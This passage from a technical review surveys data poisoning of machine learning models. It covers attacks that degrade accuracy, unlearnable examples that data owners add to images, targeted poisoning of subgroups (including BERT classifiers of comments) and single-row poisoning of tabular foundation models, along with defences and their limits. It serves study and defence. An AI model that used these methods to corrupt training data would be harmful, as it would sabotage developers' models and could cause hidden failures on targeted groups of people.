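- **Adam.** This common optimiser rescales each update, so training cannot diverge as abruptly. With 1% poison, the best validation accuracy fell only from 67.1% to 66.3%. With 20%, it fell to about 62%, and the network took 22 passes to reach it instead of 4.
- **Early stopping.** Keeping the best model from earlier in training limited the damage, but 1% poison still lowered accuracy considerably under plain gradient descent.
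- **Robust aggregation.** Multi-Krum discards gradients that lie far from their neighbours. It blocked most of the simpler attacks at low poisoning fractions. With Little is Enough at 5%, it accepted 91% of the poisoned gradients, and accuracy fell sharply.
- **Tighter limits on the images.** The attack weakened when poisoned images had to have valid pixel values, and weakened further when they had to be almost identical to real images.

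Vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, also took more poison to disrupt. Bouaziz and colleagues trained them with Adam, but the simpler attacks could still ruin their accuracy when a large enough fraction of the data was poisoned, so the optimiser is not a dependable defence.

In Hoang's tests, the attacker injected gradients instead of data. Such tests can greatly overstate what poisoned data would do. When Bouaziz and colleagues injected harmful gradients, 1% was enough to reduce the convolutional network to random guessing, even with Adam. Poisoned images aimed at the same gradients only slowed its training.

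### Linear layers on pre-trained networks

Many developers start with a feature extractor, a network that someone else has already trained on a large collection of images. They keep its weights fixed and train only a linear layer on top, using a smaller labelled dataset. If an attacker poisons this dataset, the extractor, which is the high-capacity part of the model, cannot change to fit the poisoned points. With 512 features and ten classes, the linear layer has about 5,000 weights, far too few to fit 50,000 arbitrary labels.

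Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) attacked such linear layers on CIFAR-10 in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*. In one setting, the extractor was a ResNet-18 trained on the same CIFAR-10 images without their labels. In the other, it was a ResNet-50 trained on a different kind of data, ImageNet. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, with 3% added poison.

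| Attack | CIFAR-10 extractor | ImageNet extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient Canceling, no limits on images | 29.54 | 39.35 |
| Gradient Canceling, images limited | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| Poisoned features inserted directly | 36.61 | 43.02 |
| Feature matching | 6.30 | 21.53 |
| Feature matching, abnormal images removed | — | 7.21 |

Without limits, the attack severely lowered accuracy, but its images had pixel values about 100 times the normal size in the first setting and 290 times in the second. Restricting pixel values to the normal range and keeping the images similar to real ones removed about nine-tenths of the accuracy loss.

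The third row shows why by assuming that the attacker can skip the images and insert features directly into the linear layer's training data. This attack did enormous damage with only slightly unusual features, so the linear layer itself is easy to poison. It is harder to find a normal-looking image that the extractor turns into the desired features. The extractor therefore protects the linear layer much as a limit on feature values protects an ordinary linear model.

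Feature matching is meant to overcome this difficulty. It finds harmful features, picks the training image whose features are closest to each, and then adjusts that image's pixels to bring its features closer. In the ImageNet setting, 181 of the 1,500 poisoned images had abnormally large pixel values. Removing these images reduced the accuracy loss from 21.53 to 7.21 points, which is still well above the poisoning fraction.

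Lu and colleagues conclude that a shift between the pre-training data and the new data makes a model easier to poison. Every attack they compared did more damage in the ImageNet setting. But the two settings also differ in network, pre-training method, number of features and image size, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the shift. Higher clean accuracy did not protect the model much. With a vision transformer as the extractor, the linear layer reached 98.9% on clean data, but feature matching still lowered its accuracy by 6.33 points after the abnormal images were removed.

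### Filters and partitions

Common filters do little against poison that resembles clean data. Against Total Gradient Descent Ascent on the MNIST convolutional network, removing the 3% of examples with the highest training loss reduced the accuracy loss only from 1.11 to 1.10 percentage points. Sever reduced it to 0.98.

Training many models on separate parts of the data offers stronger guarantees but can lose more accuracy than it saves. In Lu and colleagues' tests of Gradient Canceling, 0.8% poison lowered the accuracy of the MNIST convolutional network by 2.77 points. Splitting the data among 1,200 networks reduced this loss to 1.66 points but lowered clean accuracy from 99.13% to 95.53%. The defended model was therefore less accurate under attack than the undefended one. The defence was worthwhile for logistic regression, whose clean accuracy fell by only one point.

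None of these tests used metagradient poison, which would be a harder test of any defence.

### How much of the earlier robustness was weak optimisation

The table compares the main attacks in which the attacker prepares all the poison before training begins. The last column shows the accuracy lost divided by the percentage of poison.

| Attack | Model | Poison | Points lost | Points per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
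| Back-gradient | MNIST convolutional | 3% added | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Total Gradient Descent Ascent | MNIST convolutional | 3% added | 1.11 | 0.4 |
| Total Gradient Descent Ascent | CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | 3% added | 5.54 | 1.8 |
| Gradient Canceling, pixels unlimited | CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | 3% added | 13.73 | 4.6 |
| Gradient Canceling, valid pixels | CIFAR-10, smooth training | 2.5% replaced | under 1 | under 0.4 |
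| Metagradient, valid pixels | CIFAR-10, smooth training | 2.5% replaced | 14.4 | 5.8 |
| Metagradient, valid pixels | CIFAR-10, standard training | 2.5% replaced | 10.2 | 4.1 |

For CIFAR-10 networks facing a well-informed attacker, most of the apparent robustness came from poorly optimised attacks. Under the same limits on pixels, the metagradient attack, which uses a better search, did more than 14 times as much damage as Gradient Canceling. That comparison may overstate the metagradient attack's advantage, because it can also adjust labels, whereas Gradient Canceling changed only the images in Lu and colleagues' experiments. Total Gradient Descent Ascent is a stronger baseline, since its poisoned images looked normal and still lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.54 points. The metagradient attack did roughly three times as much damage per unit of poison as Total Gradient Descent Ascent,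 but this ratio is only a rough guide because the networks and training procedures differed.

Engstrom and colleagues attribute Gradient Canceling's poor result to the limit on pixel values. On MNIST, the same kind of limit reduced the attack's damage to a convolutional network by only about 40%. The limit could plausibly have a larger effect on CIFAR-10, given the results on pre-trained extractors, although the poisoned images in those experiments also had to resemble real ones.

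Weak optimisation of attacks does not explain all of the robustness. Networks lose little accuracy to random label flips at these poisoning fractions, and an attacker who knows neither the model nor the training data cannot directly run the metagradient attack. The evidence is less clear for MNIST because Engstrom and colleagues reported results only for CIFAR-10.

The damage also depends on how much of the training data an attacker can control. Carlini and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale dataset. In a collection of 400 million images, that is 40,000 images, whereas 2.5% would be 10 million. If accuracy fell by 5.8 points for each 1% poisoned, poisoning 0.01% would lower it by about 0.06 points, though nobody knows whether the damage scales in proportion. Bouaziz and colleagues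 argue that much larger fractions are realistic, since an estimated 5% to 15% of Twitter users are bots.

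## Poisoning every training example

The owner of a dataset can alter every example in it, whereas outsiders rarely control more than a small share of a training set. Unlearnable examples are training examples that the owner has altered slightly so that models trained on them predict badly on unaltered data. *Learning to Confuse* (Feng, Cai and Zhou, 2019) gives the example of an organisation that releases internal data for academic research but does not want the recipient to build a good model from it. Later work is mostly meant for people who publish photographs or artwork and do not want developers to scrape them.

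According to *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024), the owner typically perturbs every image, keeps the labels correct and changes no pixel value by more than 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to white. The images look unchanged to people, but networks trained on them often do little better than guessing on clean images.

### How a shortcut displaces the real features

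The perturbations act as a shortcut, an easy feature that predicts the training labels but not the labels of clean test data. *To See is Not to Learn* (2026) describes the standard way to make one, called error minimisation. The owner alternates between two steps:

1. Train a network on the perturbed images.
2. Hold the network fixed and adjust each image's perturbation, within the limit, to make the training loss as low as possible.

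Most poisoning attacks are designed to raise a loss, but lowering it can also keep a network from learning from the pictures themselves. Once the network can predict an image's label from the perturbation, its loss on that image is close to zero, so training on the image changes the weights very little.

Suppose each of the 100 points in the linear example also has a background coordinate, which is +1 for half of each class and −1 for the other half. This coordinate is unrelated to the class, so training on clean data gives it a weight of zero. The shared coordinate, which equals the true class, gets a weight of 0.50, and the model classifies every new point correctly.

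The owner now shifts the background coordinate of every training point by 3 in the direction of its class. The background becomes 2 or 4 in class +1 and −2 or −4 in class −1, so it predicts every training label. Gradient descent gives it a weight of 3/13, or 0.23, while the weight on the shared coordinate falls to 2/13, or 0.15. New points are not shifted, so their background is +1 or −1 regardless of class and outweighs the shared coordinate. The model fits all 100 training labels but misclassifies half of all new points, no better than guessing.

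A shift of 3 is large compared with the other coordinates, but small changes to many pixels can add up. On a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 1.7.

Local fitting gives no protection here because every training point carries the same pattern, and the model fits that pattern with a weight that affects all its predictions. The model can still use the private coordinates to fit each point individually, but it relies on them less because of this shortcut. Their weights have an average size of 0.023, compared with 0.05 on clean data. Extra capacity would allow the model to represent more complicated rules but would not make training favour them.

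In *UTOPIA*, He, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for regularised logistic regression. As the shortcut becomes stronger relative to the real features, the weight on the real features shrinks towards zero. They conclude that accuracy on clean data can then be no better than guessing. This conclusion depends on the random noise of a fixed size that their proof adds to the weights, because shrinking a linear classifier's weights would not otherwise change its predictions. In the example of the 100 points, the harm comes instead from the weight on the background, because the background of new points varies for reasons unrelated to their class.

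Experiments confirm that networks learn the perturbations. When Feng and colleagues gave their trained networks the perturbations alone, the networks predicted the labels with 73% to 95% accuracy on three datasets. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that networks learn features of both the images and the perturbations early in training, but soon come to rely on the perturbations.

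Some perturbations push accuracy below chance, so they do more than hide the real features. Feng and colleagues' convolutional network for MNIST got only 0.25% of clean digits right, compared with about 10% for guessing. To be wrong so consistently, the network must have learned to tell the digits apart to some extent but attached the wrong labels to them. These perturbations could change a pixel by up to 30% of its range, so they were easier to see than most.

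### Perturbations from a linear classifier

Owners usually need a deep network to design the perturbations. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, use only a linear classifier, which they first train on the clean images. They then adjust each perturbation to meet two goals:

- The classifier should predict the image's label from the perturbation alone.
- When the perturbation is subtracted from the image, the classifier should find all classes equally likely.

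The owner subtracts the perturbation from the image and publishes the result. Perturbing CIFAR-10 this way took 41 seconds, compared with 15 hours for robust error minimisation, one of the slower methods. The table shows percentage accuracy on clean test images for networks trained on clean images and for networks trained on perturbed images.

| Network | House numbers (10 classes) | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ImageNet subset (100 classes) |
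|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.6 → 15.9 | 92.1 → 12.8 | 72.7 → 2.1 | 66.0 → 2.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 95.3 → 18.2 | 89.5 → 20.3 | 65.9 → 1.2 | 71.2 → 2.3 |
| VGG-19 | 95.2 → 9.1 | 90.6 → 15.2 | 64.6 → 1.4 | 36.0 → 1.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.9 → 11.6 | 93.5 → 17.7 | 75.2 → 1.2 | 77.0 → 3.1 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 96.0 → 28.5 | 91.9 → 14.1 | 70.7 → 1.0 | 71.3 → 2.2 |

Larger networks had no consistent advantage. ResNet-50, which has about twice as many weights as ResNet-18, did better on CIFAR-10 and worse on CIFAR-100. *The Pen is Mightier than the Pixel* (2026) suggests that large vision-language models, which process images and text together, may resist existing poisoning methods better, partly because of their larger capacity. It also credits their more comprehensive training, so any added resistance may not come from capacity.

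When Liu and colleagues added randomly chosen training perturbations to clean test images, the network predicted the class of the perturbation, not the image, 96% of the time. The deep network had therefore learned a rule simple enough to come from a linear classifier.

Liu and colleagues propose that unlearnable examples work by making deep networks behave more like linear models. They test this indirectly, by moving every pixel of a test image a small step in the direction that raises the loss. This lowers accuracy more if the network is close to linear, because the slope of the loss at the image then better predicts the loss further away. With half the training images perturbed, a step of 1/255 lowered accuracy by 44 points, compared with 28 for a network trained on only the clean half. All eight poisoning methods they tested made the drop larger.

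This is weak evidence for their explanation. A network that relies on faint patterns would be sensitive to faint changes whether or not it was close to linear. The half-perturbed network also had 90% accuracy before the pixels moved, so becoming "more linear" in this sense had not ruined its accuracy.

A shortcut also does not have to be linear, as long as the network that the developer trains can learn it easily. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, fitted logistic regression to several versions of the CIFAR-10 training set. The fitted model matched 48% of the labels on clean images, over 99% on images perturbed by error minimisation, and only 49% on images with autoregressive perturbations. Yet autoregressive perturbations, a patterned noise that convolutional networks pick up easily, can lower a ResNet-18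 to 11% accuracy.

### When some images stay clean

Accuracy recovers quickly if part of the training set is clean. Huang, Styborski and colleagues tested eight methods with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and also trained the network on the clean images alone (*Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*, 2024). The last column gives Liu and colleagues' results for their own method. All figures are test accuracies in percent.

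| Share perturbed | Eight methods | Clean images alone | Linear-classifier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.9 | 93.9 | 92.1 |
| 20% | 92.6–94.0 | 92.4 | 91.2 |
| 40% | 91.2–92.7 | 91.7 | 90.1 |
| 60% | 89.9–90.9 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| 80% | 85.7–88.1 | 77.4 | 82.3 |
| 90% | — | — | 77.0 |
| 100% | 10.4–32.5 | — | 12.8 |

In Huang and colleagues' tests, perturbing 80% of the images lowered accuracy by six to eight points, and perturbing the remaining 20% lowered it by another 53 to 77 points. The first 80% therefore lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 points for each 1% of the data, whereas the metagradient attack lowered it by four to six points per 1%.

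The linear example behaves the same way. If the owner leaves 12 of the 100 points unshifted, three for each combination of class and background, the weight on the shared coordinate rises to 0.23 and the weight on the background falls to 0.21. The shared coordinate now outweighs the background, so the model classifies every new point correctly. The background does not predict the labels of the 12 clean points, so the model uses the shared coordinate to fit them.

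Liu and colleagues explain the recovery in terms of gradients. Let α be the perturbed share, η the step size and g the average gradient of the clean images. If the average gradient of the perturbed images is perpendicular to g, one small training step changes the loss on the clean images by

−η (1 − α) ‖g‖²

With 80% of the images perturbed, the clean loss still falls, at a fifth of the usual speed. The perturbed images don't affect it.

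Their measurements show that this is only approximately true. They trained networks on perturbed data and compared the gradients of clean and perturbed versions of the same images. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, began between 0.62 and 0.73 and approached zero within ten passes through the data. Perturbed images can therefore help at first. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a network trained on 20% clean and 80% perturbed images was 8 to 11 points more accurate than one trained on the clean images alone. Some of that gap may reflect fewer training steps on the smaller dataset. Liu and colleagues resampled the clean images to keep the dataset the same size and still found a gain of six points when 90% of the images were perturbed.

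These results suggest that a single owner who perturbs a few thousand images in a huge scraped collection will not ruin the resulting model, but can make those images much less useful to the developer. Liu and colleagues estimate that adding 45,000 perturbed images helped about as much as adding fewer than 5,000 clean ones. When they perturbed only one class, most of the damage was confined to that class.

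### Countermeasures

A developer who suspects that images carry perturbations can try to remove or weaken them. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and converting to greyscale removes patterns that depend on colour. Data augmentation trains the network on randomly altered versions of each image. Adversarial training is slower but often more effective. At each step it searches for the small change to each image that most raises the loss, then trains on the changed image. The network learns to ignore changes of that size, including many shortcuts.

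Self-supervised learning first trains a network without labels, usually to recognise altered versions of the same image, then uses labels only to train a simple classifier. It weakens many shortcuts because the random alterations distort the perturbations. The table shows Huang and colleagues' test accuracies, in percent, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with every training image perturbed.

| Perturbation | Standard training | Adversarial training | Greyscale and JPEG | Self-supervised |
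|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 89.6 | 82.4 | 90.6 |
| Error minimisation | 32.5 | 89.3 | 82.1 | 88.5 |
| Robust error minimisation | 18.9 | 34.5 | 80.0 | 86.7 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 27.2 | 20.1 | 72.1 | 87.8 |
| Autoregressive | 11.0 | 72.9 | 82.8 | 86.9 |
| Class-specific filter | 21.9 | 48.6 | 21.9 | 66.6 |
| Filter with partial restoration | 10.4 | 32.2 | 29.4 | 43.2 |

For the first four kinds of perturbation, at least one countermeasure restores accuracy to over 80%. Robust error minimisation resists adversarial training because it designs the perturbations with an adversarially trained network. The one-pixel shortcut resists it because adversarial training prepares the network for small changes to many pixels, not a large change to one.

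The last row is a method Huang and colleagues developed in response to these countermeasures. It applies a different random filter to the images of each class, then a second filter that restores most of the original picture. The resulting pattern runs through the whole image, so cropping or compression does not easily remove it. The method may also change the image more than the usual limit allows. Liu and colleagues found that the simpler filter method changed CIFAR-10 pixels by an average of 22/255. When they restricted it to 8/255, accuracy under standard training rose from 25% to 87%.

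The linear-classifier method holds up well against eight kinds of augmentation, with accuracy between 11% and 19%. It does worse against compression. Accuracy returned to 77% at the strongest JPEG setting, compared with 84% for clean images compressed the same way. Adversarial training with changes of up to 4/255 restored accuracy to 83%, compared with 86% on clean images. Liu and colleagues call it a practical victory that the developer needs so much computation. That may deter some developers, but anyone willing to do the computation gets a usable model.

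Hapuarachchi and Xiong reach a similar conclusion about neural tangent generalization attacks. In these attacks, the data owner designs perturbations using a mathematical approximation of how very wide networks learn, and so does not need to know which network the developer will use. After adversarial training, a VGG-19 network reached 83% accuracy on the perturbed images, compared with about 85% on clean ones. In an earlier experiment described in the review, researchers raised accuracy from 41% to 82% by estimating the linear pattern in the perturbations and removing it. Hapuarachchi and Xiong suggest designing the perturbations with an adversarially trained network and making them harder to separate linearly.

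Linear patterns are also easy to detect. If logistic regression fits almost every label in a difficult image dataset, the developer has good reason to suspect a shortcut. This test would not detect autoregressive perturbations.

*Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) proposes attaching a small visible sticker to every image. The sticker also warns collectors that they do not have permission to use the image. Like the one-pixel shortcut, it makes large changes in a small area. Zhang and colleagues expect developers to adapt, and describe the contest as an endless game. Developers have one lasting advantage because they can keep trying new countermeasures, while owners cannot change images after releasing them.

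### Random forests and boosted trees

Tree ensembles are also vulnerable, though the evidence is more limited. Feng and colleagues trained a random forest of 300 trees on their perturbed MNIST images and found that it also did badly on clean digits. Anisetti and colleagues, by contrast, found that forests lose almost no accuracy when an attacker corrupts the features of up to 35% of the training points. In that case, the forests could still learn from the uncorrupted points which features predicted the labels.

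MNIST may be especially easy to poison this way. Most of its background pixels are exactly zero, so if the owner slightly brightens one of them in every training image of a class, a tree can identify that class with a single split. On clean test images that pixel is zero for every class, so the split can't distinguish them.

He et al. tested XGBoost on tables after perturbing every row. They found pairs of correlated features, changed the more influential one to obscure the real pattern, and added a shortcut to the other. The ranges below cover perturbations designed on four kinds of neural network. The paper does not report XGBoost's accuracy on clean data, so the last column gives the accuracy of those four networks instead.

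| Dataset | Classes | XGBoost, perturbed (%) | Neural networks, clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 2 | 57–62 | 87–88 |
| Obesity levels | 7 | 27–35 | 86–96 |
| Japanese vowels | 9 | 30–38 | 95–98 |

XGBoost normally does well on data like these, so most of the gap is probably damage from the perturbations. Neither study varied the depth or number of trees, so neither shows whether extra capacity helps or hurts an ensemble. They also did not test trees on partly perturbed data, which leaves open whether a few clean rows would restore a tree ensemble's accuracy as they do for image networks.

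## Harm that average accuracy does not show

If a flexible model confines the damage from poisoned points to nearby inputs, an attacker can choose which kinds of input to target. The model may then fail on one kind of vehicle or one group of people while its average accuracy hardly changes. Local fitting makes such an attack easier, because clean data elsewhere in the training set do little to counteract it.

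### Learners that decide group by group

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) proves a theorem about this weakness for data divided into k subpopulations, which are non-overlapping groups of similar examples. A learner is locally dependent if its prediction for a group depends only on the labels of the training points in that group. With two classes, such a learner makes the fewest training mistakes by giving every member of a group the group's majority label.

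The theorem states that an attacker who adds at most n/k points to a training set of n can defeat any learner of this kind on one group. The smallest of the k groups has at most n/k members, since that is the average size. The attacker copies each of its members and reverses the label. The group then contains equal numbers of both labels, and nothing in the data shows which labels are genuine.

For example, suppose 10,000 training points fall into 100 groups. The smallest group has at most 100 points, so the attacker needs at most 101 mislabeled copies to outvote it, about 1% of the clean total. Adding only 100 could leave a tie. If the group has 100 points and ten of their labels already disagree with the other 90, 81 added copies are enough. An attacker who can relabel existing points instead of adding new ones needs only 51 flips in a group of 100 matching labels.

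If the groups are equally common at test time, getting every member of one group wrong lowers overall accuracy by one percentage point. Causing this failure in all 100 groups would take slightly more poisoned points than clean ones. The learner therefore looks about as robust as a nearest-neighbour classifier by average accuracy, although 1% of poisoned data is enough to make it wrong about every member of a chosen group.

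The attack needs fewer poisoned points when groups differ in size. In Jagielski and colleagues' example, the smallest of five groups makes up 1% of the population. In a sample of 1,000, that group will almost certainly have no more than 20 members, so 20 poisoned points are enough, fewer than the 200 given by n/k.

The theorem also explains why no purely automatic defence can solve the problem. A learner that ignored small groups with surprising labels would misclassify the groups whose surprising labels are correct. Someone who can check the labels can tell poisoned groups from genuine ones. Jagielski and colleagues suggest using a diverse, carefully annotated validation set, though its owner would have to know which groups an attacker might choose.

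Jagielski and colleagues cite earlier work by Vitaly Feldman showing that nearest-neighbour classifiers and overparameterised linear models are locally dependent, and suggesting that neural networks are too. But real models are not perfectly locally dependent. In Jagielski and colleagues' own experiments, no group lost all of its accuracy, even when the attacker added twice as many poisoned points as the group had members.

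### Poisoning a cluster of similar examples

The attacker in these experiments never sees the training data but has a separate dataset of the same kind. The main version of the attack has four steps:

1. Train a network on the separate dataset.
2. Sort the examples into 100 clusters according to the network's internal representation of them.
3. Choose a cluster and take examples from it.
4. Give all of these examples the same wrong label and add them to the training set.

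The table shows the results when the number of added data points equals the size of the cluster. The figures are averages over the five clusters that lost the most accuracy, with losses in percentage points. UTKFace contains photographs of faces, which the model classifies by gender. VGG-16 is an image network and BERT is a language model, and both had already been trained on other data.

| Dataset | Model | Points added (share of training set) | Accuracy lost in the cluster | Accuracy lost elsewhere |
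|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network | 121 (0.5%) | 32.7 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, all layers trained | 181 (0.7%) | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| UTKFace | VGG-16, last layer trained | 48 (0.7%) | 13.2 | 0.3 |
| UTKFace | VGG-16, all layers trained | 38 (0.5%) | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| IMDB film reviews | BERT, last layers trained | 171 (1.4%) | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| IMDB film reviews | BERT, all layers trained | 136 (1.1%) | 12.9 | 0.5 |

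In each pair, the model with more trainable weights lost far more accuracy in the chosen clusters. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that larger models learn decision boundaries specific to each group. The comparison does not isolate the effect of capacity, because the models also differ in how they were trained, and the five worst clusters differ between models. The largest loss in a single cluster was 74 points, on CIFAR-10.

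The losses outside the clusters look small but apply to many more test examples. If the CIFAR-10 clusters are as common in the test set as in the training set, the attack on VGG-16 lowered overall accuracy by about 0.4 points through errors inside the cluster and 1.3 points through errors outside it. Roughly three-quarters of the new mistakes were on images the attacker did not want to affect. Some of this may be ordinary variation between training runs. If not, the damage was less local than intended, and a 0.7% poisoning attack that lowers overall accuracy by 1.7 points would count as an effective availability attack by Suya and colleagues' criterion.

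The damage depends heavily on how the attacker clusters the images. When the attacker clustered CIFAR-10 images by their raw pixels, the five worst clusters lost 18.7 points of accuracy on average, compared with 32.7 when the attacker used the last layer of the small network. Groups of images that the model represents similarly are easier to poison than groups that are similar by other measures. When the attacker found the clusters with a different network, a ResNet-50, poisoning lowered VGG-16's accuracy on the chosen images by only about 16 points.

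Poisoning can also harm groups defined by personal characteristics. On the Adult census data, the attacker targeted Black women whose education ended with high school and added twice as many mislabelled records as the group had members. The model's accuracy on this group fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

Standard defences gave uneven protection. One of them, TRIM, repeatedly trains the model and discards the points it fits worst. If 30 poisoned points join a group of 20 clean ones, the model may fit the poisoned points, and TRIM then discards the clean ones. When Jagielski and colleagues added twice as many poisoned faces as there were clean ones in a cluster, TRIM eliminated a 48-point drop in accuracy in one cluster but let the drop in another grow from 24 to 26 points. Activation clustering, which looks for unusual patterns in a network's internal responses, found every poisoned face in one test,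 but it also discarded a quarter of the training set, so the drop in the poisoned cluster only shrank from 22 to 19 points.

### Larger models are usually easier to poison this way

Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, studied model size more systematically, in 1,626 poisoning experiments. They defined groups by annotations such as religion or hair colour and relabelled existing members of one group at a time. The table shows the largest model's extra accuracy loss in the poisoned groups, as a percentage of the smallest model's loss.

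| Dataset | Models compared | Half of the group relabelled | Two-thirds relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | Logistic regression and small neural networks | 82% | 89% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | Four BERT models | 27% | 45% |
| CelebA (photographs of celebrities) | ResNets with 11 to 45 million weights | 0% | 22% |

The trend has exceptions. With two-thirds of the labels flipped, the largest language model was less accurate than the smallest on 21 of the 32 groups of comments, which leaves 11 where it was not. The size of the group also mattered:

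- In the smallest groups, no model lost much accuracy. The average loss was 4 points on the comments and 9 on the photographs.
- In medium-sized groups, model size often made a large difference. One such group consisted of 314 non-toxic comments that mention Buddhists. When the attacker relabelled two-thirds of them as toxic, BERT Tiny lost 2 points of accuracy on the group and BERT Medium lost 82.
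- In the largest groups, all the models lost about the same amount. The attacker had changed so much of the training set that even the small models changed their predictions.

The result for the smallest groups seems to contradict Jagielski and colleagues' theorem, in which the smallest group is the easiest to attack. Their own clusters were also small, some with fewer than 50 members, and the model still lost a great deal of accuracy on them. Those attacks probably worked because the clusters were already compact in the network's internal representation. An annotation can pick out people or comments that the model does not treat as a group, so a few wrong labels among them have little effect on the rest. Gupta and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the differences between datasets. The Adult records state the characteristics that define each group, whereas a network has to infer hair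 colour or age from a photograph.

It is easiest to see why smaller models resist by looking at a linear one. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) attacked thousands of groups in synthetic data and the Adult dataset. They estimated how much poison it takes to make a linear SVM misclassify half of a group. The best predictor was the difference in clean-data loss between the clean model and another linear model that gets the group wrong but otherwise fits the clean data as well as possible. A group is easy to attack when the second model's loss is only slightly higher. Neither the group's size nor the clean model's accuracy on it predicted how much poison was needed.

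A linear model has a single boundary, so it often cannot misclassify a group without also misclassifying the group's neighbours, whose correct labels counteract the poison. On one dataset with two well-separated classes, the attacks that Rose and colleagues illustrate needed poison equal to 5% to 36% of the training set, whereas 1% was enough for the locally dependent learner in the earlier example.

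If a model has enough capacity, poisoning can change its predictions for almost any distinctive group without affecting the rest, so clean data from other groups do not protect that group. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with 25 clusters of points on a plane. When they poisoned one cluster, the boundary of a logistic regression barely moved, but the boundary of a network with two layers of 300 units bent around the poisoned points.

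### One poisoned row

The smallest possible target is a single prediction. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested this in October and November 2026 on TabICL and TabPFN, tabular foundation models that use labelled rows as context in place of a training set. The attacker knows the features of the target row and replaces one randomly chosen labelled row with a row that has exactly those features and the wrong label.

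The tests covered 30 datasets with two classes and at most 2,400 labelled rows each. Alparslan counted only targets that the model had classified correctly before the attack. One poisoned row reversed 53% of these predictions in TabICL and 65% in TabPFN, averaged over the datasets. Three copies of the row reversed 94% and 97%. The same copies with the correct label reversed almost none, so the wrong label caused the reversals.

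Alparslan measured performance on other predictions with the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The AUC changed by no more than 0.001 on average.

Alparslan also trained three ordinary models on the same poisoned tables. One poisoned row reversed 98.7% of the random forest's predictions, 52% of those made by the boosted-tree model CatBoost and 1.8% of those made by logistic regression. The forest's result is expected, because most of its trees train on any given row and reproduce that row's label.

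The usual robustness ranking of these models reverses for predictions at the mislabeled points themselves. Random forests fit each scattered wrong label very locally, so they lose little average accuracy, but one wrong label almost always decides the prediction at its own location. Logistic regression can fit that label only by moving a boundary that every other row helps determine, so one wrong label is less likely to change its prediction there.

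Poisoning changes the two tabular models' predictions in different ways. TabPFN takes a weighted vote among the labelled rows. When one poisoned row reversed a prediction, it had only 31% of the weight on average, but it also raised the weight of the genuine rows of the wrong class from 11% to 45%. In TabICL, the poisoned row moved the model's internal representation of the target towards the wrong class.

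A single copy reversed every prediction in both models on one dataset and none on another. A single copy never reversed a prediction in either model when the table already contained a genuine duplicate of the target with the correct label.

Alparslan chose the most conspicuous version of the attack. A check for labelled rows identical to the one being classified finds every poisoned copy, and without an attack it flags only about 2% of test rows. A copy with slightly different features would get past this check, but Alparslan did not test how well such copies work. The attacker also needs write access to the table, which people who record cases in a company's database may well have.

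### How a small class can fail unnoticed

Overall accuracy is an average over classes, weighted by how common they are in the test set. If an attack affects only one class, which makes up a share β of the test set, then

loss of overall accuracy = β × loss of accuracy on that class

The loss within the class cannot exceed 100 percentage points, so overall accuracy cannot fall by more than β, and the same is true of any group. The 314 comments that mention Buddhists are about 0.12% of the CivilComments training data. If they are equally common in the test set, an 82-point loss of accuracy on them lowers overall accuracy by 0.1 points. That drop would go unnoticed on a test set of 10,000 examples, where the measured accuracy of a 90% accurate model has a standard error of 0.3 points from sampling alone.

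*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) applies this argument to a network that identifies vehicles by their sound. The dataset contains about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne, of which 84.4% are of cars and 2.7% are of trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings, 0.5% of the dataset, as cars. On average over three training runs, the network then classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, while overall accuracy remained at 87.6%.

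These figures make the attack look more impressive than it was. Only about 182 of the truck recordings were in the training set, so the attacker changed the labels of 26% of them. A model that always answered "car" would have been 84.4% accurate, only three points less than the trained network.

The figures are also hard to reconcile. If the clean network had recognised all the trucks, calling 96% of them cars should have lowered overall accuracy by 2.6 points, but the reported accuracy did not change. Either the clean network already misclassified many trucks, or the poisoned network happened to be more accurate on other vehicles. Dahme does not give the clean network's accuracy on trucks, which would show which explanation is right. The largest attack also has 192 relabelled truck recordings, more than the training set contained.

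If predictions for the other classes stay the same, overall accuracy can fall by at most β. This cap follows from arithmetic and does not depend on this experiment. Jagielski and colleagues' results suggest that those predictions sometimes change, in which case overall accuracy can fall by more than β.

Reporting accuracy for each class would have exposed the attack on trucks. Groups within a class are harder to monitor because someone has to think of them first and collect enough test examples. A group that makes up 0.1% of the population has only about ten members in a test set of 10,000.

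### Memorised labels and slightly altered inputs

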